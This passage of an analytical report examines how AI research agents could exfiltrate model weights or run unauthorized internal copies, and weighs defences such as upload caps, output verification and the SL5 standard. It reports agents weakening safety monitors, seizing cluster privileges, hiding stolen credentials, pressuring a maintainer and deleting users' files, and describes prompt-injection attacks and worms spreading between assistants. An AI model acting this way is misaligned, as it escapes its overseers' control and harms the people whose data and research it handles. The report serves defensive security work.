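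How easily the agent could reach the weights depends on how the company sets up these connections. The agent has little more access than a customer if the execution server has no weights, can't reach the machines that do, and can only send prompts to a model. But if the server shares a network and credentials with the training machines, a single flaw may be enough to expose the weights. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over a research cluster after taking over a service that handled software packages.

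### How the weights could leave

Putting weights on the execution server exposes them most directly, because an agent with the weights on its own machine can by default do anything with them. Shlegeris thinks some research will probably require this, although experiments that only need a model's answers can use the shared inference server. Using the shared server is more efficient, because it can process the agent's prompts together with everyone else's, and safer, because the company can monitor every request there.

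The agent would then have to copy the file to a computer outside the company, and Shlegeris sees two obstacles to this. An execution server has little need for enough upload capacity to send a whole model, so a cap on uploads could prevent the transfer. The agent would also need an outside server that could immediately receive such a large file, and most people would struggle to name one.

The second obstacle now looks weaker than the first. In July, OpenAI's agents stored stolen credentials and other data in someone else's account on a software-hosting service. A large model would take up far more space than a list of passwords, but the agents showed they could find outside storage without help.

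Weights could also leak through a poorly separated inference server. An agent that studies how models behave has to send them prompts, so its execution server needs a connection to the inference server. If the inference server has a flaw, or accepts other kinds of traffic from the research network, the agent might take control of it and make it send the weights out. Shlegeris thinks this should be fairly simple to prevent by restricting the execution server's outgoing connections and the inference server's incoming ones.

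The July incident makes that seem a little optimistic, because OpenAI's agents had permission to contact the service they took over. However, that service could store files, create accounts and fetch pages from the internet. An inference server that accepts only prompts and returns only text gives an attacker much less to exploit, as long as the company resists adding functions for its researchers' convenience.

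A third route is through the company's code. If an agent hid an instruction in the program that serves models, and the company later installed that version on its inference servers, the instruction would run on the machines that hold the weights, with the server's permissions, even if the agent never had access to those machines.

Inference servers don't need to open connections to the internet, so the company can block those connections. But the altered code could send the weights to the harness server, which has to receive the model's output and may have internet access so that agents can browse the web. Blocking one server's internet access therefore isn't enough if it can send data to another server that has internet access.

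Shlegeris thinks changing code or infrastructure is probably the best way for a model to steal its own weights without an employee's help, at least in a company where AI does most of the work. A stronger sandbox around the execution server would not stop this. Pillar Security found a similar problem in coding tools, where an agent wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran.

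A company can review model-written code before installing it. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to report how much of this code goes into production without human review. Review becomes harder as agents write more code, and a reviewer may miss a harmful change split across several edits that each look harmless.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed on October 20 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Weakening a safeguard is different from stealing weights, but a company that relies on monitoring to catch weight theft also has to protect the monitoring from its agents.

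### Who could use these routes

A human thief, a hijacked agent and a misaligned agent could all use the same routes, though each would have different difficulties.

A disloyal employee may already have access to the weights or to people who do, and can arrange a destination for stolen weights in advance. Delaney and colleagues note that such a person might work with a foreign government or a criminal organization. They also cite Anthropic's admission, in its February 2026 risk report, that defending against sophisticated insiders required more security than the company had achieved. An agent could help an employee search for weaknesses or write a harmful code change. If the agent has more access than the employee, it could also be a confused deputy.

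An outsider could get similar help by hijacking a research agent. The agent might read an injected instruction in a dataset, a software library or a web page about machine learning, all of which researchers routinely use. The attacker can include the destination for the weights in the same text. Delaney and colleagues mostly leave outside hackers out of their framework because an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, but they make an exception for outsiders who work with an insider. The exception should also cover outsiders who hijack an agent, because the agent gives them access from inside the company.

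A misaligned agent has no outside accomplice to prepare a server. To keep running after stealing its own weights, it would also need somewhere with enough suitable chips. But it can look for opportunities during months of ordinary work, and many copies of the same model may have the same aim. It might also try to persuade an employee to help, much as Claude Mythos 5 tried to pressure a software maintainer in AISI's test.

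Removing the weights from the execution server blocks the most direct route for both kinds of agent. It also stops an employee who has access only through that server, but not one who can enter the data center or log in to the storage system as an administrator.

### Unauthorized copies inside the company

A misaligned agent could start another copy of the model on the company's own machines, without the usual safety measures, instead of taking the weights elsewhere. Shlegeris calls this a rogue internal deployment.

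The simplest version requires weights and chips on the execution server. The agent writes its own harness, a short program that sends prompts to the model and carries out the responses, and uses it to run a copy of the model on that server. This harness doesn't have to include the official harness server's safety checks or record what the copy does. The weights never leave the company, so a limit on outgoing data would not stop this.

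An agent without the weights could still write a harness and use it to send prompts to the official inference server. Shlegeris thinks this would be easier to prevent, because the company controls that server and can look for requests that clearly come from an unauthorized agent. The agent could also try to alter the official harness or serving code, which might make the unauthorized copy look like part of the normal service.

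An unauthorized copy could do harm that the original agent's permissions were meant to prevent. Delaney and colleagues describe ways that a rogue model or person could sabotage research from inside, such as corrupting training code or inserting bad examples into the data for the next model. The effects could build up over several generations of models and be hard to detect. A copy would still need credentials to change the code or data, so an agent with narrow credentials would gain mostly computing time and freedom from monitoring by starting one.

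Finding an unauthorized copy of a model may be difficult because running models is a normal part of AI research. A job that loads a model and sends it thousands of prompts could be an experiment, a test or an unauthorized agent. A company could compare the jobs on its chips with a list of approved work, but an agent with permission to launch experiments could label an unauthorized job as an approved one.

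Monitoring has also missed some authorized agents. Charnock and colleagues describe a March 2026 assessment in which a METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitoring did not cover agents outside Claude Code and missed calls to sub-agents entirely. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but at the time its monitors of models' reasoning did not cover the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An unauthorized copy could go unnoticed in such gaps without fooling a monitor.

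### Should a company treat its agents as insiders?

Companies protect themselves from outsiders and from their own staff in different ways. A social network has to assume that some of its users are malicious, so it tries to write software that keeps other people's messages private no matter what anyone types. These limits are static, meaning they don't depend on a person noticing something wrong.

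The network's engineers need much broader access, because they have to repair the software and sometimes examine the machines that hold the messages. The company relies more on human supervision for them. A colleague reviews each code change, two engineers may have to approve a sensitive command, and security staff investigate unusual behavior. An employee who abuses this access can be fired or go to prison.

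Shlegeris argues that AI research agents will be hard to secure because they will need an employee's wide and detailed access to do their work but, like outside users, will outnumber the people trying to guard against them. Static limits can't protect everything the agents have to access, and the company won't have enough people to supervise them all as it supervises its engineers. In Shlegeris's experience, security staff at AI companies often plan instead for agents that work through a small, carefully locked-down set of tools. Shlegeris thinks they are underestimating the problem but is not certain that agents will need such broad access.

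Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) similarly argues that agents, like employees, need deep access, so rigid boundaries alone can't remove the risk.

Critics reply that companies don't give their human engineers unlimited access either. A team might release features faster if every programmer could change the live database, but most companies don't allow it, because one mistaken command could destroy the data. Companies could limit agents' access in the same way by dividing the work among them. One agent might read part of the code, test changes in a sandbox and propose them for review, while another installs approved changes but can't write any. A third might monitor training runs without permission to alter them.

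Agents could also start with little access and request more when a task requires it. A person who had to request permission a thousand times a day, one database record at a time, would probably quit, but an agent wouldn't get bored, and software could grant many of the requests automatically. One critic guesses that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit from no more than 20% of the access. This is only a guess, but the research tasks in the table do differ greatly in how much access they require.

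The weights are also easier to isolate than most company secrets. An engineer investigating a fault in a customer database may have to look at customer records, but an agent can use a model without seeing its weights. A company can therefore put a strict boundary around the inference machines and still give agents considerable freedom elsewhere.

Shlegeris's supporters answer that every restriction on an agent creates a step that a person or another program has to carry out. If a company wants agents to handle whole projects, those steps will slow the work down, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to remove them. Requests for more access also need a careful reviewer. Claude Code's users approved more than 90% of permission requests, and a research manager who faces hundreds a day might do the same.

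Separate roles may also protect less when one model fills them all. An accountant and an electrician would have trouble agreeing on a scheme to cheat their employer, partly because they want different things. Two copies of a misaligned model might share a goal, so one could knowingly approve a harmful change that the other wrote. OpenAI's agents cooperated in July even though the company had meant to isolate them from each other. Having a person or a different model review the change would help, but a person is slower and a different model may be worse at the task.

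OpenAI's figures partly support each side. Agents already work more hours than the researchers who direct them, so people cannot realistically supervise every action closely. But at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, the agents are still closer in scale to a large staff than to a social network's millions of users. The agents' success rate at monitoring training runs, which requires little more than read access, suggests that narrow roles can already be useful.

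Longer tasks are harder to fit into narrow roles. An agent that finds a fault in a training run may then need to fix the code, test the fix and restart the job. Together, these steps require most of the access in the table's first three rows. The Rundown AI reports that Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline at Anthropic, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Claude needed broad access to investigate and test, but a person decided whether to change the live system.

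The critics are probably right about much of today's work, especially where an agent needs only logs, a test machine or a model's answers. Shlegeris's argument is stronger for agents that study a model's internals or rewrite the software that serves it. Static limits can keep an agent that studies internals away from the weights only if researchers find a way to study a model without holding its file. Static limits also can't be used to check whether an agent's change to the serving software is safe to install.

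## Can research agents work without being able to send the weights out?

An agent whose code runs on a separate machine from the weights can't simply copy them. But the weights have to be on some machines, and an agent, an employee or an outside hacker might take one of those over. An upload cap limits the loss if that happens by restricting how much data can leave those machines in a day. The cap applies wherever the data goes, whereas an allowlist fails if a thief can collect the data from an approved destination, as in the Claude Cowork case.

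Caps on outbound data suit model weights because a leading model's weights may take up terabytes, whereas a list of passwords fits in a short message. Researchers and customers mostly want text from the model, which takes up very little space, so a company can try to set a cap that lets the text through but makes copying the weights take months.

### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs depends on four quantities:

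time to steal = weight size ÷ (compression factor × thief's share of the link × daily cap)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the weights before sending them. The thief's share is the part of the permitted traffic that can carry stolen data, since the rest carries answers users are waiting for.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and outbound data is capped at 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who controls the whole link and can't compress the weights needs 2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 days to send them out. Compressing them fourfold reduces this to 50 days. If the thief can use only a tenth of the link, sending the compressed weights takes 500 days.

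Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, explain why slowing a theft helps. If it takes days or weeks, staff have a chance to notice and stop it, which they don't if it is very fast. If it takes years, the model may no longer be worth having by the end. The cap has to cover all the machines together, because 10,000 servers could each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights.

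A cap only delays the theft, so someone still has to notice it before it finishes. In the summer of 2026, more than three weeks passed between the day OpenAI's agents took control of its package service and the day the company connected its test to the Hugging Face attack. With detection that slow, a cap that allowed a theft within a week would not have been much use.

### Greenblatt's estimates

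Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) sets out the idea in detail, while noting that it was probably already well known. Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that a cap could fairly cheaply stop attackers from taking the weights unless they broke through the data center's physical security, and about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defense even without such a guarantee. These are rough guesses, and Greenblatt disclaims expertise in security.

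The proposal depends on how much text a model produces over its lifetime. Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens in all. If each token could be compressed to 0.1 bits, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. In a small experiment included in the post, Fabien Roger compressed text to below 1 bit per token, but the results suggested that 0.1 was unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights.

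Even then, a thief would have trouble using most of the permitted traffic to smuggle out the weights. Customers would notice if their answers turned into nonsense, and answers that still read well can carry only a little hidden data for their length. The company can also keep a lot of text inside the data center. It doesn't have to send users' prompts back to them, and it can often hold back the model's reasoning and rejected drafts.

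Greenblatt recommends enforcing the cap with simple equipment, such as a cable that physically can't carry more than a certain amount of data, and having several independent devices measure the traffic. This seems wise given that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained enough control over a cluster to open new connections from the internet. Agents with that much control might raise a limit set in software, but they couldn't change how much data a cable can carry.

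A cap protects smaller models less well. They take less time to copy, and companies often use them to produce far more text, which requires a higher cap.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic has limited outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these controls preliminary and more experimental than most of the roughly 100 other security measures introduced with them. The company did not publish the size of the limits. It expected them to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very hard to take the weights before being detected, which implies that they were not yet that low.

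The bandwidth controls also helped Anthropic detect and respond to attacks, because it first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Its security systems can also block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. Anthropic said that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the controls were a step toward this.

Anthropic designed these 2025 protections against criminals, ordinary insiders and similar attackers, but not against sophisticated insiders or state hackers who target the company specifically. A research agent with wide access may be closer to a sophisticated insider, so the protections are weak evidence that a company could contain such an agent.

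### Compressing the weights

A thief can send the weights out faster by compressing them first. Companies already compress models, but they need the compressed model to run quickly. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can instead accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training, which costs far less than training a new model.

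The researchers report that weights can be compressed 16 to 100 times with little loss, though the evidence is much stronger for the lower figure. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens to repair it. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters received much less repair training, and its score fell further, from 70.5% to 65.5% after roughly fivefold compression and to 48.5% after roughly tenfold.

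The higher figure comes from a model with 70 billion parameters. The compressed numbers stayed close to the originals at 0.1 bits per parameter, but Brown and colleagues did not fully test what the compressed model could do. Their results suggest that larger models are easier to compress, which would be bad for the companies with the most valuable models. In the illustrative example, 16-fold compression would cut the time needed for the theft from 200 days to 12.5.

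Brown and colleagues also estimate how quickly a thief could steal a model with 1.8 trillion parameters by hiding data in its answers to 200,000 accounts the thief controls. They assume that a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data and the thief can compress the weights 32-fold. These assumptions give the following times.

| What an average user receives each day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
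|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 to 5 hours |

If the company has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft on any given day, then with text alone, compression would raise the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2% to 83%.

The kind of output matters even more than compression. Adding one image a day makes the theft about 50 times faster. A company can avoid this by generating images and speech on other machines, so the machines with the most valuable weights send out only text. Research agents mostly need text and code, so they are easier to serve under a low output cap than customers who want video.

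Brown and colleagues tested three changes to the weights as defenses. Training a model to be harder to compress increased its compressed size by only 3 to 10%. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, failed because a thief could undo much of the rearrangement. The most promising defense was a hidden watermark that records which data center a copy came from and when. It survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, though it may help a company find the leak afterward.

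### Compressing the outputs

The company can use compression too. If it makes the model's outputs ten times smaller, it can lower the cap tenfold, and the theft takes ten times as long. If the thief also manages to make the weights ten times smaller, the two effects cancel out.

The usual method requires a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate, with one copy next to the strong model and another outside the cap. The weaker model predicts each token the strong model writes. A token it rates as very likely takes almost no data to send, and less likely tokens take more. The copy outside makes the same predictions and uses them to reconstruct the text.

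In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) improved this method by training versions of the weaker model for different subjects. On real conversations with chatbots, this reduced the compressed text from 18% of the original size to 9%, or roughly 1.5 bits per token. That is still about 15 times Greenblatt's optimistic figure. Asking the strong model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible also roughly halved the data, but it changed the wording.

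The saving could be important for research agents. An agent that produces 50 tokens a second all day generates about 17 megabytes of plain text. A cap of 10 gigabytes would be enough for about 580 such agents, or about 12,000 if the text were compressed to 1.5 bits per token.

The most extreme method sends only ten bits, which are a large model's answers to ten yes-or-no questions. A small model attempts a problem, asks the questions about its attempt, and revises its work using the answers. On easier tests, this let the small model solve 23 to 72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved before, compared with 7 to 38% on harder tests.

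Most of that gain probably came from asking the questions, not from the large model's answers. On one set of school mathematics, the small model recovered 19% of these problems when it answered its own questions and 23% when the large model answered. On a coding test the figures were 36% and 38%. The large model could also see the correct solution while answering, which it could not do in real research. The method might work for checking a calculation, but an agent that has to write a new training program needs to send more than ten bits.

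Compression methods also fail if the two copies of the weaker model make slightly different predictions, which can happen because of small rounding differences between machines. A company would have to solve that problem before thousands of agents could rely on the system.

Keeping the strong model's reasoning on the machines that hold its weights reduces the data sent out, but it makes monitoring harder. OpenAI's monitors now read its agents' reasoning to look for signs of trouble. Here, the monitor would have to run on the same machines as the weights, which adds software to the machines that most need protection.

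### Checking that the outputs came from the model

A thief who controls an inference server can hide stolen data in its answers. At many points in a sentence, several next words would be equally natural, and the thief can use the choice among them to encode a small part of the data while the answer still looks ordinary to the reader.

Rinberg and colleagues proposed a way to detect data hidden in a model's answers. Models use random numbers to choose among likely tokens, and a starting value called a seed determines those numbers. If the company records each prompt, answer and seed, a trusted server can rerun a random sample of the requests. An answer without hidden data should come out almost the same, while one with hidden data will contain tokens that the model would not have chosen.

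The results can differ slightly because computers may round numbers differently when they are busy. This can change which token is chosen when the top two candidates are nearly tied, and a careful thief can hide data in those choices. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that, on one 30-billion-parameter model, their method would leave the thief less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about 1 terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

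In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (October 2026) found that the method needed a better alarm. Depending on the model, 41 to 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. They tested a simple alarm that went off at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous. It missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed and went off on every honest series of answers used for comparison. The 2025 work had not specified how to combine evidence from many answers, so they tested only one simple way to do so.

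Their replacement gathers evidence slowly. It starts with a score of 1 and updates the score after every answer:

new score = old score × (1 + s × (A − q))

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and 0 otherwise. The company measures q, a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. The method sets s, the weight given to each new answer, using only earlier answers. Honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average, so the score rarely becomes large. The full method averages seven such scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1% however long the method runs, as long as honest traffic stays as it was when the company measured q.

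This caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Thieves who knew the seed and used only near-ties were harder to catch. On one model, the alarm missed all of them over 250 answers, even when they leaked 0.03 bits per token. The method protects weights much better than small secrets, because at that rate a thief would need about 260 trillion tokens to send a terabyte but only about 8,400 to send a 256-bit encryption key.

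Verification also relies on parts of the company's systems that agents might help maintain. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the trusted server or the records, that the thief can't predict which answers the server will repeat, and that no data leaks through other channels, such as the timing of messages. An agent that can edit the logging code could undermine the whole scheme.

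The check confirms only that the model wrote the text. If an agent reads a secret file and puts its contents in an answer, the trusted server will produce the same answer from the same prompt, so the answer will pass the check.

### Giving agents the use of a model without its file

Caps and verification assume that someone has already reached the weights. Other measures make that less likely while still allowing research.

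The simplest option is to give agents query access, so they can send prompts to a model but never hold its weights. A similar service can handle fine-tuning. The agent submits training data and settings, the service trains the model near the stored weights, and the agent then prompts the new version.

Experiments on a model's internals need more data. Suppose a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 numbers for every token, at two bytes per number. Recording all of them takes 2 megabytes per token, so 5,000 tokens would use up a daily cap of 10 gigabytes. The analysis therefore has to run next to the weights and send out only a summary, such as a chart or a list of the strongest signals.

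To help with the volume of data, Greenblatt suggests putting researchers' servers next to the data center that holds the weights, and separately capping the data that enters this research area and the data that leaves it for the outside world. If an agent ran a million test prompts and reported one table of results, the million answers would count toward the inner cap, but only the table would count toward the outer one. The company could therefore make the outer cap very strict.

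Agents can also do much of their work on smaller models. They can often debug a data loader or test a new training method on a model with 3 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, that model's weights take up 6 gigabytes and could be sent out in a single day under the illustrative cap, so the company has to choose small models whose loss it could accept. Results from small models don't always hold for large ones, and some behavior appears only in the strongest models, so someone eventually has to run the experiment on the large model itself.

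A job queue can control what happens on the cluster. The agent submits a program, and the queue limits which files the job can open, how many chips it can use and how long it can use them. The job should run with the submitting agent's own permissions, not those of a shared account. A compute quota limits how much damage or waste one agent can cause before it has to ask for more compute, but it won't stop a job from reading a file.

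Code that will run on machines holding the weights needs stricter checks, such as approval by two people. Anthropic requires employees who want access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. It also requires extra reviews of some code changes to sensitive repositories, along with digital signatures that show who made each change.

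Two-person approval works best when such changes are rare. In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Having Claude help with review is sensible for a small edit to a test, but riskier for code that runs on inference servers if the same model also wrote that code.

### The proposed highest level of security

A state operation comparable to 1,000 expert hackers, with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion, would probably get past many of these measures. Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level of a scale that the research institute RAND published in 2024, describes protection that could plausibly stop such attackers. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, describes a joint project by AI companies, chip makers, data center operators and security specialists to write a standard for reaching SL5.

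*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first published as a draft in March 2026, is designed mainly for a company that is close to fully automating its AI research. Under the standard, the whole research network has no connection to outside networks. Within it, the most sensitive weights are kept in separate areas called weight enclaves, and hardware limits how much data can leave each one. The limit should hold even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the attack.

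Agents can still do a good deal in this design by writing and running experiments on the research network, outside the enclaves. They work there in confined environments with few privileges, so their code doesn't need full human review. Code that runs inside an enclave must pass testing and carry a digital signature, and nobody may program interactively next to the weights. Important operations on the weights need two authorized people, at least one of whom has passed the strictest background checks.

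Working inside an enclave would slow some research considerably. A researcher who studies a model's internals often looks at one result, changes a line of code and tries again, but each new version would have to be tested and signed first. Agents couldn't browse the web, and the company would have to screen all outside data for hidden attacks before letting it in. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this screening reliably against a skilled attacker.

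The cap also interferes with training one model at several sites. The sites must regularly exchange updates, and a full update contains about as many numbers as the weights, so a cap low enough to prevent theft also blocks the updates. The draft requires larger transfers to be made on encrypted physical drives, perhaps once a day, and acknowledges that this rule may make training across sites infeasible.

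SL5 is still a proposal. The task force wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and current AI chips lack some of the security features it requires. Some chips can't prevent a series of individually approved operations from leaking data when combined. The draft also has no measures specifically for misaligned models yet, although many defenses against spies should also work against such models.

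### What this means for each research task

The table applies the main measures to the six research tasks. "Permits" means that the work can continue with little change.

| Task | Upload cap | Query access and services, with no weight files | Small models only | Job queue with quotas | Two-person approval of code near the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | Permits | Permits | Blocks work on the largest runs | Permits | Permits |
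| Fixing training code | Permits | Permits | Permits early tests | Permits small tests | Slows installation |
| Launching cluster jobs | Permits, unless the results are very large | Blocks jobs that open the weights directly | Blocks large experiments | Slows large jobs | Slows jobs that run near the weights |
| Fine-tuning a model | Permits at one site | Permits standard methods, blocks unusual ones | Blocks work on the best model | Slows repeated runs | Slows new training methods |
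| Studying a model's internals | Slows, unless the analysis runs near the weights | Slows through a service, blocks on the agent's own machine | Blocks work on the best model | Slows large studies | Slows each new analysis |
| Changing the code that serves models | Permits | Permits writing, blocks tests beside the real weights | Permits early tests | Permits | Slows installation |

A company would probably combine these measures. It might let agents test ideas freely on small models, use the best model through a service, and ask people to approve the few programs that must run on the same machines as its weights. Restricting agents to small models for all their work would limit research much more than the other measures, because the agents couldn't study or improve the models the company cares about most.

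The upload cap interferes least with research at a single site, because that work mainly moves data between machines there, and the reports and code that leave are small. The other measures cause most of the delay, especially for agents that study model internals.

The measures also fit fairly well with what agents can currently do. OpenAI's agents do well at monitoring training runs, which the combined measures hardly affect. The agents still fail at most work on the code that serves models, so waiting for people to approve that code delays less useful work now than it will as the agents improve.

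### What remains exposed

An upload cap doesn't stop anyone from running an unauthorized copy inside the company. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the weights, but still potentially very harmful. If the agent gets chips through the job queue, quotas limit how many such a copy could use, but an agent that controls the queue could give itself more.

A thief could also carry the weights out on a drive. The more tightly a company limits its network, the more it has to search people leaving the building and protect the drives it uses for its own large transfers.

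Controls that stop agents from sending out the weights probably have their largest gap in protecting the company's research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), examines these secrets, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the simplest, and someone could give one away in a casual conversation. Weights are harder to send out because they are large, but these ideas have no such natural "size defense".

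Even a complicated secret is small next to the weights. A training system with 50,000 lines of code, at 40 bytes a line, takes up 2 megabytes, which is 0.02% of what a cap of 10 gigabytes a day would let out. No practical cap could stop someone from stealing it, because the agents' ordinary reports and code take up far more space. Better compression makes the problem worse, since a thief can use the same methods to fit more secrets into each message.

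These secrets may be worth as much as the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a thief can use stolen weights immediately, but can apply a better training method to one new model after another. The method is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and skilled staff, so a rival company or a powerful state may gain more from stealing it, while a small criminal group would probably prefer the finished model.

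The main defense is to apply least privilege to information by dividing the knowledge so that few people or machines have all of it. For example, an agent that fixes the data pipeline could see the pipeline's code but not the design of the next model. An attacker who hijacked that agent would then learn only about the pipeline.

Dividing knowledge among agents hinders research more than a cap on outbound data does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for research secrets than for weights, because the secrets are spread across code, documents and conversations. An agent can't improve a training method without knowing it. Agents may also find useful connections by reading across projects, but a company that wants those discoveries has to let some agents see enough that they could leak a great deal.

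## What harm can a tightly restricted agent still do, and what do the restrictions cost?

Least privilege limits an agent to the access its task requires, but that access is often enough to do damage. An agent that edits a document needs permission to change it, and the same permission lets the agent ruin it.

### Deleting the files it was given

On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was using Claude to renumber pages when it deleted his entire syllabus for the fall term and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude's apology: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept earlier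 versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

Claude needed write access to renumber the files, so a sandbox limited to that one folder would have allowed the same loss. A no-delete setting like Claude Cowork's would have blocked a deletion but not an overwrite. The earlier versions were better protection because they didn't depend on predicting what the agent would get wrong.

Cross also describes a case from September in which Claude Code deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. The user had told it to change only a test copy, but Claude misjudged where the copy ended because of a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another. It deleted more than 450 files a second, too fast for anyone watching to stop it in time. The originals would probably have survived if software that checks where links lead had restricted Claude to the test copy.

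Deletion is worse when no other copy survives. Tom's Hardware reports in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished television season, and that the show could not air.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The cases show that such accidents are not isolated, but estimating how likely they are would require knowing how many tasks agents completed safely.

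### Flawed code and false reports

An agent can also do harm through work that people accept from it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM Research tested a commercial bug-fixing assistant in 2025. When a developer tagged a bug report, the assistant read the report, searched its own copy of the project for the cause and proposed a change to the code. A developer then decided whether to accept the change.

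Anyone allowed to file a bug report could mislead the assistant. The testers wrote reports with invented error messages, and when a report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report. The testers could also get the assistant to change its own copy of the project to match the invented error. These edits didn't change the real project, but they influenced the fix that the assistant proposed. If a developer accepted a harmful fix, the flaw would enter the project and possibly other software that depended on it.

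The assistant needed no extra access, because it used commands that its developers had approved and a person with the authority to change the project would have made the damaging change. The testers could hide their instructions from the page the developer read, but the assistant still received them. The product's developers had argued that a user who tagged a report consented to "any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues reject this argument because a person can't consent to instructions they can't see. The models were from 2025, and newer ones would probably be harder to mislead, but a developer would still have to review the fix carefully.

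A tightly restricted agent can do similar harm by reporting something false. The office assistant with narrow access could write only one file, the conference summary. If that summary gives the wrong deadline for submitting papers, the user may miss the real one. People ask for summaries because they don't want to read the originals, so they are unlikely to notice the mistake.

Other agents may also read the report. Anthropic warns that a lead agent may trust a sub-agent's summary more than the web page behind it, because the summary came from inside the system. An attacker's claim could gain credibility by passing through a sub-agent. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an agent may save a false statement in its memory and keep acting on it long after the original source is gone. Restricting file and network access doesn't prevent either problem. A reader needs a way to check the report,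 such as a link from each statement to the message it came from.

### Could agents spread a worm?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green argues that personal agents could spread a worm even if every agent stayed in its own sandbox. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Green draws on the OpenAI incident, in which isolated agents used a shared package store as a message board.

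Green, quoted in Willison (2026), says a worm needs a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that will carry the message to another. OpenAI's agents left instructions in the store, and those instructions changed what other agents did. Green then imagines email, Slack, WhatsApp and shared documents in place of the store, and personal agents such as Meta's Muse in place of the test runs. Suppose a stranger's email causes one user's assistant to copy the email's text into a document that the user shares with colleagues. Their assistants read the document, and each may copy the text into more documents, all without any assistant escaping its sandbox.

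Removing every shared channel is difficult. Moody (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on tasks, sometimes posing as its administrator. Green recounts that in September OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after an agent used the domain name system to contact an outside chatbot. Some channels exist for agents, such as Moltbook, a social network that has 2.6 million registered agents according to *Agents of Chaos*.

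Whether a worm spreads depends on a number that epidemiologists also use for diseases:

R = agents that each hijacked agent reaches × chance that the message hijacks each one

If each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average (R above 1), the number of hijacked agents tends to grow. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. Suppose each hijacked assistant writes to 100 people whose own assistants read their mail. If the message works 0.2% of the time, about the rate for single attempts against Claude Opus 5 on one benchmark, R is 0.2 and the worm soon disappears. If it works 2% of the time, R is 2, and the tenth round produces about 1,000 new cases for each original one.

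These figures are only illustrative, and an average success rate may be misleading here. Many personal agents run the same model with the same harness, so a message that hijacks one will probably hijack many others. An attacker could test messages privately and release only one that worked well.

A sandbox limits what the worm can do in each assistant it infects but barely changes R, because the assistant still has to read and send messages to do its job. The table compares sandboxing with other limits.

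| Limit | Effect on a worm | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around the agent's code | Protects files and programs outside the sandbox | Reading and sending messages |
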